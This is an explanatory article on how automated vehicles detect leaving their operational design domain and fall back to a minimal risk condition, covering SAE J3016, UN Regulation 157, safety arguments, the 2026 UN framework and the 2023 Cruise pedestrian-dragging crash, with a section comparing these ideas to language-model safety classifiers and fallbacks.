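# Domain-exit detection and safe fallback in language models and automated vehicles

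## Operating domains, domain exit and the minimal risk condition

In domain-exit detection, an automated system identifies conditions or requests outside what its makers designed or permit it to handle. The fallback is what happens then instead of normal operation. Both ideas come from automated driving. A car that can drive itself on a dry motorway may be unable to do so in snow or on a city street, so its engineers specify where and when it may drive itself, and plan for a person to take over or the car to stop when it reaches those limits.

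Companies that run language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a comparable problem. They have decided not to serve some requests, for instance those for help with building weapons or breaking into computers. They need a way to recognise these requests as they arrive, and a fallback for the service to use instead of answering normally.

### The vocabulary of SAE J3016

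Most of the driving vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines terms but imposes no requirements. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) describes J3016 as the prevalent taxonomy today and reports concerns about its clarity.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to operate, such as weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. In one SAE example, a vehicle drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A system has a single ODD, however many variables define it, and works as designed only when every variable is in range. The military vehicle is therefore outside its domain after dark, even if it is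 on the base and within its speed limit. Some limits reflect what the technology can do, while others, SAE notes, reflect business decisions about revenue or risk.

Inside the domain, the system performs some or all of the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task includes steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not deciding where to go.

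SAE sorts systems into six levels by who performs the driving task and who performs the fallback. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives, sometimes with help with steering and speed. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the whole task while it is switched on. Level 5 has no ODD limits, so only Level 3 and 4 systems can leave their ODD while driving.

In J3016, fallback is the response to either a failure that stops the system from driving reliably or an exit from the ODD. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system may drive well within its domain and still have no reliable way to respond when it leaves that domain.

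At Level 3, a person, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, performs the fallback. This person need not supervise the system but must be qualified to drive and ready to respond. When the system detects that it is about to exceed its limits, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds (UN Regulation 157 sets the timing for automated lane keeping). The user then resumes driving, or stops the vehicle if that seems necessary. In one SAE example, a system built for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, and the user takes over and steers around it without needing to stop.

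At Level 4 the system must be able to perform the fallback itself. SAE calls this ability the primary difference between Levels 3 and 4. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep when the motorway ends. The car can alert them to take over, and if nobody responds it stops itself. A system that can pull over unaided when there is a clear shoulder, but needs a person when there is none, is still Level 3.

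When a Level 3 user fails to respond, the vehicle may apply what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, such as braking to a halt in its lane with the hazard lamps on. J3016 classes this as a function of the vehicle, separate from the automated driving system's own fallback, and leaves it outside the taxonomy.

Remote assistance can also keep a driverless vehicle from stopping for good. A human at a distance gives the vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle keeps driving itself. In SAE's example, a car halts for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

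J3016 gives less guidance on how a system should detect that it has left its domain. It assigns that judgement to the automated driving system and accepts that the boundary is imprecise. Suppose a system requires clearly visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It can compensate for a while by using a digital map or following the car ahead, and SAE does not necessarily count this as an exit. If the lines stay obscured for longer, the system asks the user to take over, but J3016 does not specify how long that should be. *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on automated stopping manoeuvres, also gives little guidance on detection. Its final draft left out methods for detecting failures and the decision to begin a manoeuvre, on the grounds that many different cases can trigger one and the industry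 has no agreed classification of them.

### Manoeuvre, stopped condition and safe state

J3016 defines a minimal risk condition (MRC) as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving that gets the vehicle there. ISO describes it as the response an automated system uses to perform its fallback. For example, a car crossing two lanes towards the hard shoulder is carrying out the manoeuvre, and it reaches the condition when it has parked there.

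A vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition (MRC) may still not be in a safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and "unreasonable" implies a threshold above which society does not accept the risk and the system is unsafe. The definition of an MRC contains no such threshold. It requires only that the vehicle be stable and stopped, and that the purpose of stopping be to reduce risk. A car standing in the fast lane of a busy motorway at night can meet that definition and pose less risk than if it had kept driving blind, while the remaining risk is still far too high.

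Stolte and colleagues report that the draft of ISO 21448 equated the safe state with the minimal risk condition (MRC), while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them. They agree with ISO/TR 4804 and conclude that an MRC is not necessarily safe, because it is only the condition a vehicle reaches through its built-in safety mechanisms.

Their own scheme assigns a system an operability *o(f)* for any combination of faults *f*. The value is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides that function, and −1 otherwise. A system with a value of 0 is fail-safe, and one with a value of −1 is fail-unsafe. A system with a value of 1 is fail-operational if it performs at least as well as a fault-free one should, and fail-degraded if it performs worse, as with a combustion engine whose "limp home" mode lets the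 driver finish a trip at reduced speed. A stopped vehicle scores 0 only if the stop is acceptably safe for the people around it as well as those inside, since other road users have to adapt to a car that suddenly pulls over.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, adopt the distinction and extend it to the manoeuvre, which they say can itself be unsafe. In their main example, an automated car reaches a construction site that lies outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. Halfway along, the radio connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system may not be able to stop properly because it is already outside the conditions it was designed for. The car might run into construction workers, or brake with full force and cause a rear-end collision.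 Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and judged that this fallback can be unsafe. Their assessment is conceptual and rests on assumptions rather than crash data, but it is enough to show that stopping can create a danger of its own. Brettin, Salem and colleagues propose setting the boundary of the domain by the fallback, so that a vehicle operates, with or without remote help, only where it can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition.

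Definitions of the minimal risk condition have become more modest. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British national standards body's vocabulary, lists its earlier versions. In January 2020 the term meant a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June it meant a stable, stopped condition reached to "reduce" the risk, and later versions have kept that verb. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. An amendment to the draft proposed a month earlier, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would have replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", where "mitigated" is a weaker and probably more accurate word than "minimal".

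### Which stop is the right one

BSI gives two examples of how the proper stop varies. An automated vehicle with a minor sensor fault on a highway may steer to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a halt and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures the distance to objects ahead, might have to stop immediately where it is. The proper stop depends partly on the domain, since a sudden halt is more dangerous among fast traffic than at shuttle speed, and partly on the reason for stopping, since a vehicle that can still detect its surroundings has time to look for a better place.

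J3016 lets the character of an MRC vary with the type and extent of the system's failure. In an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects that this gives the term two meanings. What he calls the attainable MRC is the state a vehicle *can* reach given everything that has gone wrong, including in the automated driving system. The expected MRC is the state the vehicle *should* reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for weaknesses in the automated driver.

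Smith works through three cases, each with a Level 4 system. In the first, a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car physically cannot reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is the best it can do and all that anyone should expect. In the second, a blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road for every vehicle, human-driven or not, and the same conclusion holds. In the third, a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors. The car is mechanically sound and the shoulder is free, but the system cannot detect whether the way there is clear, so it stops in the lane. That may be the attainable condition, but the expected one was a stop on the shoulder, so Smith thinks the automated driver has failed, even if the failure was foreseeable and perhaps forgivable.

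He argues that without the distinction, Level 4 becomes a tautology. Level 4 is defined by achieving an MRC automatically. If an MRC is whatever stop a given system can manage, every system that reliably stops achieves one, so a feature that can only halt in its lane would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear as a category. J3016 does seem to use the term both ways. One note allows an MRC to consist of a stop within the current travel path. Another describes Level 3 features that can achieve an MRC when there is a clear shoulder but not when there is none, which makes little sense if stopping in the lane counts as an MRC.

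Smith proposes, as a minimum, that a vehicle be expected to stop outside any active travel lane unless the road or the vehicle, excluding its automated driver, makes that impossible. He concedes that the line between driver and vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator could belong to either. In BSI's second example, the shuttle with the broken lidar stops where it is because its automated driver can no longer sense its surroundings, which under Smith's test puts it close to the deer case. An immediate stop may be the right action for the shuttle and still fall short of what its passengers were entitled to expect. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* similarly argues for hierarchies of such conditions, so that a vehicle has several kinds of stop available as its abilities degrade.

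### Language models and their fallbacks

In a language model service, the closest equivalent to a car's domain monitoring is a safety classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests or outputs and flags those in a restricted category. A flag on a legitimate request or user is a false positive.

Providers have five main fallbacks. In a refusal, the model gives the user none of what they asked for. In a partial answer, it gives the safe part and withholds the rest. In a model switch, a less capable model answers the flagged request. In human review, a person decides what happens next. In an account suspension, the user loses access to the service temporarily or permanently.

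The categories of Stolte and colleagues do not fit these fallbacks well, although a refusal resembles a fail-safe response, because the function ceases, and a model switch resembles limping home. The categories describe responses to faults inside a system, but a flagged request can reach a model that is working correctly. They also assume that the result is a safe state. A refusal may not be safe, because someone who needed the answer goes without it, just as a stop in the fast lane may not be safe for a vehicle.

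The proposal to give AI-based systems their own operational design domain (ODD) dates from March 2023, when Heidy Khlaaf published *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* for the security firm Trail of Bits. Khlaaf (2023) observed that nobody had extended the concept beyond automotive attributes such as physical infrastructure and weather. She objected that auditors assessed the general properties of AI models without saying what the models were for. A system such as GPT-3 has so many possible applications, and therefore risks, that evaluating its safety in the abstract becomes intractable. She pointed out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

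She therefore proposed describing an AI system's operating envelope under five headings: the application (such as health or finance), the people involved and their roles, the vector through which harm could arise (such as training data or an interface), the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through the combinations and record the hazards they find. In one worked example, a skin cancer classifier's training data under-represents some groups, which raises the risk of missing a cancer on non-white skin. Assessors give each hazard an index based on its severity and likelihood, then score it again after developers apply mitigations. A general model deployed in many fields needs a separate assessment for each intended use.

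The strength of Khlaaf's approach is that developers must name a use before claiming that the system is safe for it. Its weak point is the likelihood score, because estimating the probability of failure in a learned model was an unsolved problem, which Khlaaf acknowledges and leaves outside the paper's scope. Her operational design domain (ODD) is also mainly a tool for analysis. It helps people decide in advance which hazards to guard against, but it doesn't specify how to detect mid-conversation that a request is outside the domain, or what fallback to follow. Her headings cover users and their roles in some detail, but not what a user intends to do with the answer.

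That omission matters little for a skin cancer classifier but a great deal for a chatbot, because a chatbot's permitted domain often depends on purpose. A car can measure most of what defines its ODD using a clock, a speedometer, a map, and sensors that register rain. The measurements can be wrong, and as the faded lane lines show, someone has to decide how much deviation counts. But whether it was raining is a fact that an engineer can check afterwards.

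A request to explain how an attack on a particular kind of web server works may come from an engineer who has to defend that server or from someone who wants to break into it, and both can use exactly the same words. No instrument can measure the difference, so the provider has to infer intent from the text, the earlier conversation and whatever it knows about the account. An attacker can lie about their purpose or reword the request until it passes, a problem that doesn't arise when a vehicle detects bad weather. An honest user may have no way to prove their honesty. The provider may never learn which of the two it was dealing with, so it has to choose a fallback without knowing whether a domain exit occurred. Whether that fallback is safe therefore depends partly on how likely the flag is to be correct.

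## Automated lane keeping under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets legal requirements for a domain exit almost second by second. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car on a motorway for long periods without driver input. An active system performs the whole driving task and must manage every situation, including its own failures. The driver may use the car's display for other activities if national traffic rules allow it, but must stay belted in the driver's seat and available to take over.

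The regulation entered into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. The original text capped speed at 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), so that it has some chance of reaching the hard shoulder.

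The driver is what SAE J3016 calls a fallback-ready user. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must stop itself. The UN calls this a minimum risk manoeuvre, but under J3016 it is optional failure mitigation.

### Recognising the exit

A driver can switch the system on only when several conditions hold. The car must be on a road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates the two directions of traffic. Weather and infrastructure must allow operation, the system must have passed its self-check and have no safety-relevant failure, and the data recorder must be working. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available. If any condition lapses during the drive, the system must normally respond immediately with a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request that the driver take over.

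The driver's state is one of the boundary conditions. The system issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. Unless at least two of these signs have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue the transition demand, which is followed by a minimum wait of 10 seconds. A car could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, between the driver's last sign of availability and the start of the minimum risk manoeuvre. The delay is tolerable because the road and weather are still within the system's domain and only the driver, who serves as the backup, is unavailable.

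The regulation treats other exits differently according to how much notice the system has.

| Kind of exit | Examples | When the system must ask the driver to take over | Earliest start of the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The car's exit from the motorway | Early enough for the car to be stationary before the event, even if the driver never responds | 10 seconds after the demand |
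| Unplanned event | Road works, bad weather, missing lane markings, a load falling from a truck | On detection | 10 seconds after the demand |
| Failure that stops the system meeting the regulation | Loss of a sensor the system needs | Immediately on detection | 10 seconds after the demand |
| Severe failure of the system or vehicle | Loss of power, brake failure, sudden loss of tyre pressure | Immediately on detection | At once |

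The regulation defines an unplanned event as one that is unknown in advance but very likely to happen, so the term covers only events that someone has anticipated. Manufacturers must declare the types of situation in which their system will hand control back to the driver, and the severe failures that will make it start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. The system must also recognise *all* situations in which it needs to hand over control, which is much harder, and the regulation leaves the method to the manufacturer.

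### From the demand to the stop

A transition demand begins with a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration. At the same time, the car's display must suspend whatever the driver was watching or doing on it. Within four seconds, the system must escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, add a physical cue such as vibration or a jolt of the brakes.

Meanwhile the system keeps driving. It may slow down for safety but must not stop unless something such as an obstacle requires it. If traffic stops the car during this phase, the hazard lights must come on within five seconds.

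The driver can end the sequence at any point by taking control, but pressing the brake pedal without holding the steering wheel slows the car without switching the system off. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to the demand, the system checks that they are attentive, for instance that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also complete the handover by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. These rules guard against a half-awake driver switching the system off by accident when nobody is ready to drive.

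If the driver has not taken over, the system starts the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) at least 10 seconds after the demand to do so. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder very briefly to rouse the driver, or during a severe failure. The emergency manoeuvre is a separate function for imminent collisions. Any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, and the system continues driving once the danger has passed.

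The car must stop in the place that achieves "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", which include the traffic, the environment and the system's own failures. In Bryant Walker Smith's terms, this is the attainable minimal risk condition (MRC) rather than the expected one, because a car that has lost the sensors it needs for a lane change may lawfully stop in its lane. Only cars that operate above 60 km/h must be built with the ability to change lanes, so the allowance is narrower for them.

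To change lanes during the manoeuvre, the car shows its direction indicator in place of the hazard lights and normally waits three seconds before starting the change. In an ordinary lane change, the system must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 m/s², while during the manoeuvre it aims to stay within 3.7 m/s². If the system detects no vehicle behind, it must still assume that a fast one is about to appear at the limit of its rear sensors. For a regular lane, the assumed speed is 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

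Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver must restart the engine before reactivating automated lane keeping. This ensures that a person intervenes before the system drives again, although the cause of the exit may remain. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes a supplement, adopted in June 2025, that revised the terminology for the system's status after such a restart.

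The two central figures, 10 seconds and 4 m/s², come from the amended text published in March 2023. GlobalAutoRegs lists four later supplements on matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes by heavy vehicles. No change to either figure appears in its summaries of them.

### How far the car travels

These figures determine how much road the fallback uses. Suppose that a car holds a constant speed *v* during the wait *t* and then brakes at a constant rate *a*. The distance it covers is

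*d = vt + v²/2a*

With *t* = 10 s and *a* = 4 m/s², the results at the regulation's old and new speed limits are:

| Speed | Distance during the wait | Distance while braking | Total | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

(The rounded parts for 60 km/h add up to 202 m.) When the speed slightly more than doubles, the total distance grows by a factor of about 2.6, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A longer wait or gentler braking is also lawful, and either would increase these distances.

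For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway at a known junction, the calculation gives the latest point at which the car must request that the driver take over. At 130 km/h, that point is 524 m before the junction, and the system can locate it from a map and the car's position. A system that detected the end of the motorway only on reaching the junction would travel another half-kilometre on a road it was not designed to drive on.

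Unplanned events are harder to handle because the car may not have enough distance left when it detects them. If it detects road works 300 m ahead at 130 km/h and issues a transition demand at once, it reaches them after about 8.3 seconds, before the minimum risk manoeuvre is allowed to begin. The car has followed the timing rule but still has to deal with the road works.

The regulation covers this gap with other duties. The system must keep driving during the wait, adapt its speed to the conditions, and be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any operating speed. As an idealised example, suppose the same car slows at a gentle 2 m/s² throughout the ten seconds. It covers 261 m instead of 361 m and is down to 58 km/h when the manoeuvre starts. It then needs another 32 m to stop, so it halts after about 294 m, just short of the road works.

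A system also needs some competence beyond its stated domain. A car that enters a bank of fog may have to drive in it for ten seconds or more while it waits for the driver to take over, and then find a place to stop. Exit detection therefore has to be partly predictive. The system needs to recognise fog from a distance, or detect that its sensors are losing range, while it can still detect objects far enough ahead to slow down and stop. The regulation goes some way towards this by requiring manufacturers to base the system's top speed on how far ahead it can detect objects. The system must also check its detection range continuously and lower its own speed limit when current conditions reduce what its sensors can do.

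Shortening the wait would reduce the distance but leave the driver less time to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. Harder braking would shift some of the risk to the people behind. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the following driver must react within the time gap between them to avoid a collision. At 60 km/h, the regulation requires the automated car to keep a gap of 1.6 seconds from the car in front. A human following at that distance has 1.6 seconds to react if both cars brake equally hard. The human has somewhat longer if the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s² and the human can brake harder, but loses that extra time if the car ahead brakes at its limit.

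### Justifying the monitor

The regulation specifies what must happen after the system recognises a domain exit, but manufacturers also have to show that the system will recognise one. An approval body inspects the manufacturer's safety approach and documents, and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. No set of tests can include every kind of weather, road marking or sensor fault, so the manufacturer also needs to explain why the tests support a general claim about safety.

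*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The argument is written in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to them. The top claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), which in this example includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall.

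Three sub-claims support it:

- The system correctly classifies the value of each domain parameter, such as the type of road or the amount of snow.
- It compares those values with the permitted ones and correctly identifies an exit.
- Once it has identified an exit, it actually carries out the minimal risk manoeuvre.

The system must measure a condition, compare it with a limit, and pass the result to the part that plans the stop. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. A camera may mistake heavy snow for light snow, so the system compares the wrong value with the right limit. The system may measure the snow correctly but apply the wrong limit. Or it may recognise the exit, but a software fault may stop the message from reaching the part that plans the stop. If each step succeeded in 99 exits out of 100, and the failures were independent, about 97 exits in 100 would lead to a manoeuvre.

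In the example, the general template contained only the first two sub-claims, and the researchers added the third when they adapted the template to the truck. They consider the omission a probable flaw in the template that developers should correct for future projects. More broadly, they argue that developers should build the argument alongside the vehicle, starting at the concept stage. An argument written at the end tends to be shaped by whatever evidence has accumulated. Starting early would expose the gap where the third claim belongs while there is still time to design a test for it.

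Loba and colleagues propose continuing to check the safety argument after the trucks go into service. They use safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show developers when a claim may no longer hold. One indicator is the false negative rate for snowfall, which is how often the system fails to detect snow that is there. If the rate is too high, developers could revise the threshold, change the sensors or narrow the domain. Another is the share of triggered manoeuvres that reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). If that share is too low, developers could need to change the manoeuvre.

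These measures are sensible but would be difficult to use alone. A truck that fails to detect heavy snow does not record the failure, so the false negative rate has to come from an independent source, such as weather records or people reviewing the video. The success rate covers only manoeuvres that started, so it omits every exit the monitor missed. It also counts any minimal risk condition as a success, including a stop in a live lane that still poses an unreasonable risk.

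Neither indicator measures detection delay or false alarms, although an unnecessary stop on a motorway is also dangerous. At 130 km/h, detecting an exit five seconds late leaves 181 m less road for the fallback. The case study is meant to illustrate a method, and it reports no field data and sets no thresholds. Its main value here is that it separates perceiving the conditions, judging that they amount to an exit, and acting on that judgement, since good results for one are not evidence of good results for the others.

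### Letting the fallback set the boundary

In the fog example, the car most needs its sensors for the manoeuvre when they work least well. Brettin and colleagues propose that remotely operated vehicles drive only where an adequate minimal risk condition remains reachable, a rule that addresses this problem.

Operators of remotely operated vehicles currently choose where to drive mainly by network performance. The researchers object that nobody can guarantee a radio connection well enough to base a safety case on it. They would instead equip the vehicle with a dedicated system for the fallback manoeuvre and permit remote operation only where that system works. Developers would then plan for lost connections and have to prove the reliability of the manoeuvre instead of the network.

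The proposal also fills a gap in J3016. In the construction-site example, the vehicle has already left its domain when the connection degrades, so a fallback planned only for the moment of exit would not cover the degradation.

Brettin and colleagues also define a minimal risk manoeuvre more strictly than most definitions do. In their view, a vehicle that brakes without analysing its surroundings is not performing one, even if it stops. A manoeuvre that minimises risk has to take account of who or what is nearby, as became clear when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in October 2023.

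Regulation 157 already applies the rule in some cases. It permits speeds above 60 km/h only for cars with a better way of stopping. It also requires the car to stop before the boundary if the driver does not respond to a planned event, but does not require this for unplanned events. A stricter version would limit the car's speed so that it could complete the whole fallback within the distance over which the system can confirm that conditions are suitable. If that distance were 300 m, a car that held its speed for ten seconds and then braked at 4 m/s² could travel at no more than about 84 km/h.

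Under this rule, the vehicle drives in fewer places or more slowly. The rule would exclude some trips that would almost certainly have gone well, because the developers cannot show what would happen if something went wrong. How much it restricts driving depends on what counts as "adequate". If any stop in the lane is adequate, the operating domain hardly changes, whereas requiring the vehicle to reach a hard shoulder would exclude many roads.

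### The 2026 global regulation

The lane keeping rules cover one function on one kind of road, with a driver available. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a wider global framework for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework has two parallel texts because countries approve vehicles under different legal regimes. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement.

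Regulation 185 has not yet completed the treaty process. According to a United Nations (2026) notice, the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless countries object within six months of being notified. That period ends in late January 2027 at the earliest.

The new framework depends more on the manufacturer's own argument for safety. The texts rely on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case combines the kind of structured argument that Loba and colleagues describe with the evidence for it. This approach suits exit detection because a fixed list of tests could never cover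 all the domains that different manufacturers will choose. But it also makes approval depend more on whether the authority can find the weak claim in a long argument.

Some details of the fallback requirements were still changing shortly before adoption. One May proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, changed the wording to "mitigated risk condition", as the proposal for Regulation 185 did. It also removed the square brackets that marked a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² as provisional, the same figure as in the earlier rules.

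Other questions were left for the next phase of work. In April 2026 the drafters considered an explanatory passage suggesting that two classes of automated vehicle would handle this fallback differently. They had not fully explored those differences and recommended leaving the passage out for the time being, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council later proposed that, when too little time remains for a handover, the system should fall back to a minimal risk condition instead of following a deactivation procedure, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under this proposal, the vehicle would use its own fallback in the case of the road works 300 m ahead.

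Regulation 157 will remain in use alongside the new rules. A proposed supplement described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 only if the manufacturer already has approval for that system under the broader regulation. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the Chinese standard requires a Level 3 system to perform the fallback manoeuvre if the user fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes to do so.

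## The Cruise pedestrian-dragging crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped. Its software then selected a pull-over as a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), and the car dragged her underneath it.

Most of the public evidence comes from a document that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It contains two reports commissioned by Cruise, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials and the other a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, describes Exponent as known for working with defendants and criticises redactions that hide even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the two reports' timelines and advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the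 best possible light. That caution matters most for conclusions that defend the car's performance. Exponent's list of the software's errors is easier to accept because it goes against Cruise's interest.

### From the first impact to the final stop

At about 9:29 pm the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light changed, both cars started across the junction. A pedestrian on the far side was crossing against her signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver later fled.

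The times below are Exponent's, counted from the moment the robotaxi struck her. Koopman read the first two speeds off Exponent's graphs.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
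| −0.25 s | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It moves off to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | It registers a fault and begins to stop | at most 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that, to avoid the collision, the car had to request braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, the instant she landed in its lane. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car physically had enough time to avoid her if it had responded at once. By Exponent's own figure, a car that began braking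 within 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her would have stopped short of her. The robotaxi did not brake that early because its software predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian without considering that the two might collide.

The car's second movement is harder to excuse, because Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, far too short for anyone to intervene. Remote assistance staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

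### Three errors and one precaution

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated its severity and chose a response. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car was struck. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side collision, it would make a milder "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road before parking.

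The car's first error was recording the wrong position for the pedestrian. It had tracked her correctly until the Nissan struck her, then lost her and detected her only intermittently. Just before impact, she was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane.

That mistake led to the second mistake, about which part of the car had struck her. The software inferred the point of impact from where the nearest tracked object had been a moment earlier. Because the track was in the wrong place, the software recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her. Exponent calls this error the root cause of the car's second movement.

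The third error, about the car's own location, was independent of the other two. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, as an outermost lane stop requires. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software determined that the car still had to find an acceptable place to park. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still even though the software had selected the wrong response.

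The software sometimes failed to identify the pedestrian as a person, but this did not affect its choice of response, because after a collision it treated everything except motor vehicles and similarly large objects as a vulnerable road user. The designers had taken no similar precaution against errors about where the impact occurred. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise's chief legal officer described the California licensing authority's main concern as the car's failure to tell a person from an object beneath it. On Exponent's account, that failure was not why the car chose to pull over.

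Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. The car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and carried out the fallback Cruise had specified for one, which injured the pedestrian further. Koopman treats this as a functional insufficiency, a term from the safety standard ISO 21448 for a design that cannot handle a situation even when nothing has broken.

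The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a further misdiagnosis, and its software never registered that she was there. As her body resisted the car's movement, one wheel turned at a different speed from the others. According to Luu's notes, the car flagged this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. The supposed fault put the car into a degraded state, meaning its driving ability was reduced, and the fallback for that state was to stop. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, the distance Cruise had programmed it to search for a place to pull over.

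### The recall and the regulators

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The software could make a car pull over when it should stay put, after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It estimated that the old software could produce another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles, so the problem could easily have gone undetected through road driving alone.

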